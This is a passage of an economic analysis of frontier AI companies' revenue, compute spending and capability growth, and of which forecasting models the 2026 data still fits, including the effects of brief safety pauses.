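Anthropic reportedly calculates its run rate in a slightly unusual way, multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, then adding the two (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in another post by Willison, 2026). The report relied on one unnamed person, but the result agrees with the accounts. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion, a little below the run rate at the end of that quarter, as expected for a growing company.

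OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. Its second-quarter revenue implies a run rate of about $27 billion, well below the $40 billion estimated for July. Sacra reports that OpenAI's run rate grew 35% between the start of July and mid-August, which would explain most of the gap.

The two companies' totals are not strictly comparable either. Futurum Group points out in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic reports revenue gross, including its cloud partners' share, which inflates its revenue relative to rivals that exclude that share. This affects growth rates less, as long as the proportion of sales made through partners stays about the same.

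### OpenAI's revenue and its computing capacity

Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and gives figures for both. She measures compute in gigawatts, the electrical power of the data centres.

| Year | Compute | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

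The elasticity of revenue to compute over the two years is

ln(20/2) / ln(1.9/0.2) = 2.30 / 2.25 = 1.02

so 1% more compute went with about 1% more revenue. The figure is less exact than it looks. Since 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding, the elasticity could lie between 0.91 and 1.14. Newer chips also perform more operations per watt, so the amount of computation grew faster than the power. If chips improved by 40% a year, the elasticity of revenue to computation would be about 0.8.

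Friar adds that more compute in those years would have brought faster growth. An elasticity of 1 cannot show this, because revenue also pays for compute. If OpenAI always spent the same multiple of its revenue on data centres, compute would rise in proportion to revenue, whatever made revenue rise. The elasticity would then be 1 even if extra compute brought in no customers. Friar herself says that better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of compute.

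Whether compute or revenue grew first doesn't show which drove the other. Friar says that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, so it orders capacity for the sales it expects. New data centres can then open before the revenue arrives, even though they were built to meet expected demand. Three annual figures are also too few to detect a delay of some months.

Anthropic's accounts show that revenue need not grow at the same rate as compute. The first row below uses growth rates from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, and the second uses those in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The third row is derived from Sacra, which puts revenue at 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third quarter.

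| Comparison | Growth in revenue | Growth in compute expense | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, 2025 to 2026 | 14.7× | 4.0× | 1.9 |
| First nine months, 2025 to 2026 | 13× | 4.3× | 1.8 |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.47× | 1.77× | 0.7 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute tripled over a year. Extra capacity alone cannot explain the increase. The company may have moved chips from research to serving customers, left fewer of them idle, or charged more for the same amount of computation because its models had improved.

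The pattern reversed in the third quarter, partly because of higher compute prices. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of the quarter's compute expense, on short-term contracts at much higher prices than under its multi-year deals. The amount of computation therefore rose by less than 77%, and revenue's elasticity to actual computation was higher than 0.7.

Investment weakens the connection further because it lets a company buy compute that its revenue could not pay for. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a November share sale and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The total is more than three times its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nvidia, Alphabet and other suppliers took part in the private placement, so some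 of the money for compute comes from the companies that sell it.

### Revenue and the ECI

AI Futures Project assumes that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The frontier has gained roughly 15 points a year, so revenue should have grown about tenfold a year. Todd estimated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew more slowly than that, though the growth rate rose each year. The last column shows how many ECI points the frontier gained for each tenfold rise in revenue.

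| Period | Revenue growth per year | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2× | 30 |
| 2025 | 4.7× | 22 |
| Early 2026 | 8× (annualised) | 17 |

If revenue depended on frontier capability in a fixed way, the last column would be constant. The 2024 figure is the least reliable because growth in the ECI sped up during that year, so the true number of points was probably below 30. That speedup doesn't explain the fall from 22 to 17.

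Individual companies don't follow a common ratio either. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year, or 25 to 31 points per tenfold rise, and Anthropic's at tenfold, or 15 points. AI Futures Project's ratio therefore matches Anthropic's, but it is meant for the leading company. The highest run rate at any company rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $81 billion in October 2026. If the first figure is for the end of 2023, that is about 3.7-fold growth a year, or 26 points per tenfold rise. At that ratio, the leading company would take about 1.7 times as long to reach any given revenue as AI Futures Project's ratio implies.

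Part of the apparent acceleration comes from adding the two companies together. The total's growth rate is the average of the companies' growth rates, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year. As the faster-growing company makes up more of the total, this average rises even if neither company's growth speeds up.

To see how much this explains, we assume that Anthropic's revenue run rate grew exactly tenfold a year and reached $9 billion at the end of 2025. For OpenAI, we use the published run rates up to then and assume 3.2-fold growth in 2026.

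| Year | Anthropic's share at the start | Growth of the total | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4% | 3.3× | 3.2× |
| 2025 | 13% | 4.2× | 4.7× |
| 2026 | 31% | 5.3× | 8× (early 2026) |

The changing mix accounts for more than half of the rise between 2024 and 2025, but only about a third of the rise in early 2026. The rest of the 2026 rise came from Anthropic itself, whose revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of the year. Todd thought this could not last because there was not enough compute to serve so many users.

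The burst of growth didn't last. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, or about 29-fold, 35-fold and 4.6-fold when annualised. To match its old trend of tenfold growth a year, Anthropic would need a run rate of $90 billion at the end of December. It had reached $81 billion at the end of October, after growing 14% that month, so it will probably finish the year only slightly above that trend.

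Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's pace once it could no longer win customers from OpenAI. Third-quarter data suggests that Anthropic's growth slowed, but OpenAI's pace was changing too. OpenAI's 35% rise in six weeks would be about 11-fold growth if it continued for a year. Some of Anthropic's slowdown may therefore reflect business that went to OpenAI, in which case the industry's revenue growth slowed less than Anthropic's.

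Anthropic's own capability index allows another test of whether revenue follows capability. If the company's revenue grew tenfold a year at the old pace of progress and depended only on capability, progress 1.9 times as fast should raise growth to 10^1.9, or about 79-fold a year. Growth in the first half of 2026 moved towards that figure, then fell far below it while METR still judged progress to be fast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR's data included models that Anthropic had not yet released. If the delay between training and release fully explains the shortfall, revenue growth should speed up again as those models are released.

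### Rival explanations

At least five explanations are consistent with revenue, compute and capability all rising together. They differ in what they predict will happen when a company gets more compute or a better model, but not both.

| Account | More compute, same models | Better model, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better models become useful for new work | Little change | A jump if the model crosses a threshold |
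| Capacity to serve users limits sales | Revenue rises quickly | Revenue rises only if the company can charge more |
| Revenue pays for compute | No change | Compute grows later, if revenue does |
| Adoption follows its own schedule | Little change | Little change at first |
| Falling prices increase use | Revenue rises if cheaper service brings in enough extra use | Depends on what the model costs to run |

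Several of these explanations can be true at once, and companies rarely change compute or capability alone. Still, the events of 2026 fit some explanations better than others.

A usefulness threshold explains how steady progress on an index could produce uneven revenue. If an agent gets a task right 60% of the time, checking its work may take as long as doing the task. At 90%, the agent may save most of that time, and a company that bought nothing before might buy a great deal. Both bursts of revenue growth fit this idea. Futurum Group attributes Anthropic's burst in early 2026 mainly to business customers and its coding agent, Claude Code. When OpenAI's run rate rose 35% in the summer, its run rate from businesses rose 50%, according to Sacra. The ECI frontier showed no similar bursts. But one can propose a threshold after any jump in sales, so the idea can be tested only if someone names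 the task and the required success rate beforehand.

The evidence on capacity is mixed. Anthropic paid a premium for compute at short notice, which a company with idle chips would not do, so it must have been short of compute. But the extra compute may have gone to research, and in the third quarter compute expense grew faster than revenue. Anthropic also lowered its prices, which a company has little reason to do when it is turning customers away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may have prompted them. Capacity therefore looks like a plausible limit in the spring and a weaker one by the autumn.

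The price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous 144%. Over longer periods, prices matter more. If the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, and prices fall as fast, revenue from one kind of work shrinks unless customers buy five to ten times as much of it. Continued growth then depends on new uses or on stronger models that sell at higher prices.

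Adoption has also been spreading quickly. Financial Express reports that the number of Anthropic customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 within a year. They already include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so their number within that group can at most double. Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers, whose spending rose about ninefold while total revenue rose about 13-fold. Under the simplest version of the adoption account, in which AI spreads from one company to the next, most of the growth should have come from new customers. The data would still fit the adoption account if AI also spreads slowly inside each company, from one team to another, since that would raise spending per customer.

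Of the five explanations, the threshold account best explains when revenue surged, and reverse causation best explains why OpenAI's revenue and compute stayed so closely proportional. Neither supports a forecast that converts compute growth into revenue growth at a fixed rate. A data centre that opened late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a delayed power connection, would provide a stronger test. If revenue growth fell during the delay and recovered afterwards, capacity would have been limiting sales.

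### How far can anyone extend the revenue curve?

The table shows when Anthropic's revenue would exceed last year's world output, starting from its run rate of $81 billion in October 2026. World output was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|
| 10× (Anthropic's long-run rate) | around the end of 2029 |
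| 4.6× (third quarter of 2026) | mid-2031 |
| 3.2× (OpenAI, 2023–2025) | early 2033 |

One company's revenue will not exceed today's world output within seven years unless AI transforms the economy first. Growth therefore almost certainly has to slow, though the curve does not show when. Anyone who argues that revenue will reach tens of trillions, and that only human-level AI could earn that much, is assuming that the growth continues, which is the point in dispute.

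Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects revenue growth to slow soon. It projected revenue of about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and over $600 billion in 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Growth would fall from 11-fold in 2026 to 2.6-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2030. The projected slowdown is more striking because the bank is selling the shares and so has reason to be optimistic. The 2026 forecast already looks a little low, though, since revenue for the year would be about $53 billion even if monthly sales stayed at October's level.

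Anthropic's share price supports the same conclusion. The opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring its revenue run rate to $8.1 trillion a year, four times that valuation. Investors know how fast revenue has grown and evidently still consider this outcome unlikely, though they may be wrong.

Revenue is still useful evidence. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Developers can train a model for the tasks in a test, but customers lose money if they pay for a model that doesn't help them, and they can stop paying at any time. Revenue also covers the messy work that METR's tasks leave out. Todd adds that competition from free models tends to hold prices below the value customers get, so revenue is more likely to understate AI's usefulness than to exaggerate it.

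His argument works best for customers who pay for results they can judge, and not all of Anthropic's revenue comes from them. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. That share of nine-month revenue is roughly $2 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, 26 times as much as a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable. Revenue rose 14-fold over the same period. The growth in revenue may therefore reflect a larger sales effort as well as better models.

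Revenue also measures usefulness only for the tasks customers pay for, which may be narrow. An AI system could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from programming and office work and still be unable to do most other jobs. Because sales are concentrated, revenue growth can also change for reasons unrelated to capability. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, and any of them could switch to a cheaper model.

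## Which futures still fit the data

AI companies and their suppliers buy chips with money they earn or raise from investors, so slower revenue growth could eventually slow compute growth. How far the compute trend can continue depends on how much money they have and how much computation it buys.

### How fast can compute keep growing?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put over $210 billion into data centres, chips and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. The 2025 total was $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Amazon and Google have told investors to expect considerably more in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank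 of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies that year.

Spending is only a rough guide to compute. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher memory-chip prices, which add no computing capacity. But AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the Bank of America figure covers the same four companies, their spending would grow 1.6-fold in 2027 and the computing capacity they add would grow about 2.1-fold. Epoch AI finds that added capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The plans for 2027 therefore suggest a mild slowdown. The slowdown would be smaller if SpaceX really spends $278 billion on data centres that year, up from $88 billion in total investment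 in 2026, as Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports.

Paying for all this is getting harder. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. After the third-quarter results, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares and that Meta is considering a $95 billion sale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's example that money was unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers, but it was published in August, before the sell-off.

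Electricity and components may set a lower limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment to continue in the coming years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Developers have planned far more data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland than the local grids can supply, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to be built. It still expects global data-centre capacity to grow from about 120 to 240 gigawatts before 2030, with AI taking about 75% of the increase, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

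To convert that outlook into compute, we need AI's current power use, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at tens of gigawatts. Suppose AI uses 20 to 40 gigawatts now and gets another 90 by the end of 2029, and computation per watt keeps rising by a third each year, as it did at OpenAI. World AI compute would then grow 2.0- to 2.3-fold a year. The table extends this rate to the end of 2030 and compares it with two other assumptions.

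| Assumption | Growth of world AI compute per year | Increase from end of 2026 to end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Added capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5× | about 39× |
| Power follows the IEA's outlook | 2.0× to 2.3× | about 15× to 28× |
| Spending rises by half in 2027, then stays flat | 2.2× in 2027, falling to 1.5× in 2030 | about 8× |

In the first row, spending has to nearly double every year. If the four companies kept their share, they would spend about $10 trillion in 2030, or 8% of last year's world output. The last row shows that compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising, because companies would still be adding better chips to those they already have.

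Forecasters disagree widely about how much power AI will use. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that AI would use 435 gigawatts by 2030, three to four times what the IEA's outlook implies. But the group's near-term compute forecast has done well so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* started from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 and assumed 2.25-fold growth a year, and chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of that year. So a shortage of chips doesn't explain why events have run somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

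Companies cannot remove these limits quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a new data centre takes one to two years to build and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five, so a factory a company commits to today would produce nothing before late 2030. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to these lead times, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

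### How much compute reaches new models?

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It grew faster than the world's supply because OpenAI took a growing share of the chips, and that share cannot keep growing this way for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share would reach about 80% within five years. If supply instead grows at the newer rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three.

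Other companies need chips too, so supply would probably start to limit OpenAI and Anthropic well before that, perhaps in 2028. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply, which roughly doubles each year in the IEA's outlook. The compute model measures growth on a logarithmic scale, where going from fourfold to twofold growth halves the rate. The "compute growth halves" case therefore plausibly describes the late 2020s, even if nobody decides to slow down. Epoch AI thinks developers could avoid it only if annual spending more than doubled every year, which would require AI to greatly accelerate economic growth.

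Compute for research could run short earlier, because customers use the same chips. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year while the share that serves customers rises from half to three quarters, its compute for research and training only doubles.

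Better chips and software relieve some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Meta says its new Muse app needs a great deal of compute to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

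The largest training runs also benefit from having many chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Planned sites would raise the record more slowly, from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, doubling it every ten months.

### Four trajectories

The data so far fit at least four futures. The table shows how much the ECI frontier could gain per year in each, using illustrative figures rather than published forecasts. Two paths count as visibly different here once they are about six points apart, roughly the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5.

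| Trajectory | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Visibly different from steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 14 | 14 | 14 | |
| Slowing as compute slows | 14 | 7 | 7 | early 2029 |
| Levelling off | 7 | 3.5 | 2 | end of 2027 |
| Acceleration through research feedback | 27 | 27 or more | 27 or more | mid-2027 |

If compute growth slows, effective compute can keep growing at the same rate only if efficiency improves faster. With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth falls to twofold, efficiency has to improve sixfold a year to maintain that rate. The yearly efficiency multiple would have to double whatever its current value, because the compute multiple would have halved.

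Whitfill and colleagues forecast the second trajectory, which assumes that capability keeps the same relationship to compute. In the table, the slowdown starts at the beginning of 2028. The gap would probably not be clear until early 2029, because efficiency takes some months to respond to slower growth in experiments and developers need time to train the affected models.

Capability will level off only if the gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers run out before researchers find a new method to replace them. The year 2027 is a good test of this because the leading developers expect their compute to keep growing quickly. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12, its power use will grow about 2.5-fold a year and its compute about 3.3-fold. A marked slowdown in capability growth that year would be hard to blame on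 a shortage of chips. A complete plateau could show up even sooner in METR's time horizons, which should more than triple by June at their recent pace.

The fourth trajectory assumes that the doubling of pace METR found at Anthropic is real, lasts, and reaches the public frontier from the start of 2027. The frontier would then gain about 27 points a year. A six-month burst would not establish feedback, since one unusually large training run could also cause it.

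### What each model predicts

The next table compares the five models in four cases. In the first, a leading developer's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and in the second that growth falls to twofold. In the third, one developer pauses large training runs for three months while its rivals continue. In the fourth, AI takes over more research while compute grows as before.

Capability growth is in ECI points a year, and revenue growth is the leading company's annual rate. The revenue figures are based on the assumption that revenue rises tenfold for every 26 ECI points, as it has at the leading company since 2023. Italicized entries are inferences from the models. The others restate what a model's supporters claim or what its equations imply at the current pace.

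| Model | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | One developer pauses large runs | AI takes over more research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +14 points; *revenue 3.5×* | +7 points; *revenue 1.9×* | *Developer up to 3.5 points behind; little change in revenue at first* | +14 points; *revenue 3.5×* |
| Calendar time | +14 points; *revenue 3.5×* | About +14 points; *revenue 3.5×* | *Frontier stays on trend as rivals advance; no change in industry revenue* | *+14 points unless research speeds up enormously; revenue 3.5×* |
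| Levelling off | *+7 points in 2027, then less; revenue 1.9× or less* | *Under 7 points; revenue under 1.9×* | *Developer under 2 points behind; little change in revenue* | *Gains mainly on checkable tasks; no revenue figure* |
| Research feedback | *+24 points; revenue 8×* | *+13 points; revenue 3×* | *Developer up to 6 points behind; revenue suffers later* | *+39 points; revenue about 30×* |
| Adoption | *Benchmarks +14 points, real work slower; revenue follows adoption* | *Benchmarks may slow; little effect on revenue for some years* | *Little effect on revenue* | *Faster research; little extra revenue until customers reorganise* |

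The feedback row comes from the formula for steady growth under feedback, assuming that research staff doubles every year and that staff and experiment compute have equal weight. Loop strength is 0.28 in the first three cases and 0.56 in the last. The row shows long-run rates, which is why the first figure is above the 14 points observed now.

When compute growth halves, the feedback model predicts 13 points a year, almost the same as the calendar model's 14. If frontier capability stayed on trend after a compute slowdown, that would count against the plain compute model, but it would not show that inputs are irrelevant, because AI's growing help with research could be making up for the slower compute growth. Only data from inside the companies could distinguish these two explanations.

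The revenue figures are less reliable than the capability figures, and the conversion breaks down at the 30-fold figure. That growth would take a company with Anthropic's October run rate to about $2.4 trillion within a year, far faster than customers could plausibly find uses for the product. The adoption model has no growth rate for the table, but it predicts that revenue will depend much less on the latest models than the other rows imply. The company that sells the latest models could still gain customers from its rivals or lose customers to them.

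### The pauses of 2026 as experiments

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after safety and security problems. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

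These pauses were far too short to separate the compute and calendar models, though a longer one might, because training would stop while time went on. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress are worth about half a point and six weeks about 1.6 points, both well within the uncertainty of a single score. All progress at a company would have to stop for about five months before its position on the public index clearly changed.

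Other things also changed along with compute. Staff lost access to some of their best models, and some staff had to work on security instead of research. The companies could use the idle chips for other work, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. A company may also delay a release for safety reasons after training is finished, which makes progress look slower to the public than it is. The models' growing capability was part of the reason for the pauses, so the pauses were not random.

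Revenue is no better a test. Both companies kept selling the models they had already released, so a few weeks without training would not have reduced sales directly. Any effect would come months later, through a delayed model, and would be hard to separate from the effects of price cuts and competition.

The pauses could still provide evidence about research feedback if the companies published internal data. The compute model predicts that research will continue at almost the same speed when researchers lose access to a strong AI model but keep their chips. The feedback model predicts a drop, with the largest in the teams that used the AI model most. OpenAI could compare weekly experiments and efficiency gains in those teams with those in teams that had relied on other AI models. The comparison would also test the staff's claim that they would give up 30% of their compute to keep their coding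 agents. It would have to account for the time each team spent on security.

METR's study of Anthropic, which ran until late October, provides weak evidence about which futures still fit the data. Anthropic's pause evidently did not end the acceleration METR found, but none of the five models predicted that the pause would.

### Observations that would separate the models

Most useful comparisons need a measure of compute as well as one of capability or revenue. Epoch AI now publishes estimates, with 90% intervals, of the compute each leading developer uses. Its data-centre database draws on satellite images and permits, and by September it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Direct evidence on how research is done still has to come from the developers.

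| Observation | What it would separate | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| ECI gain in 2027, while developers' compute still grows three- to fourfold | Levelling off (well below 14 points) and feedback (well above) from steady growth | Epoch AI's estimates of compute by developer, and the ECI |
| ECI gain in the year after developers' compute growth falls to about twofold | The compute model (about 7 points) from calendar time and feedback (13 to 14) | The same estimates, with Epoch AI's chip-sales database |
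| Longest tasks that agents complete at a fixed fraction of an engineer's wage | Continued useful progress from gains that depend on ever more spending per task | METR's task results and the cost of each run |
| Faster progress at several developers without faster compute growth | Research feedback from one company catching up | Developers' internal indices and training records, with outside checks |
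| Research output when staff lose a strong model but keep their chips | Research feedback from the compute model | Company records, mostly unpublished |
| Success on a fixed sample of real requests | A lasting gap in real work from a delay behind benchmarks | Developers' usage records and human timings; no fixed public series yet |
| Revenue when a data centre opens late | Limits on capacity from limits on demand | Epoch AI's data-centre database and quarterly company accounts |

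The first two rows need no new data collection, and the first will produce a result soonest. The first row's weakness is that Epoch AI's compute estimates include the chips that serve customers, so a developer's total could grow fourfold while its research compute only doubled. The result would then look like levelling off when the real cause was a shortage of research chips. Developers could prevent this confusion by publishing even a rough percentage breakdown of how they use their compute.

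A small version of the last test has already begun. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The cut is less than 3% of its budget, so any effect on revenue would be hard to detect.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for policymakers to revise a forecast: AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on the assumptions behind longer timelines. If the recent trend in METR's data continues, the 50% horizon would pass two working weeks in about March 2027, but only on tidy tasks with checkable results. The second trigger needs an agreed definition of "automated". An agent that writes most of the code has automated much of the work under a loose definition, but not under a strict one if a person still has to choose the experiment.
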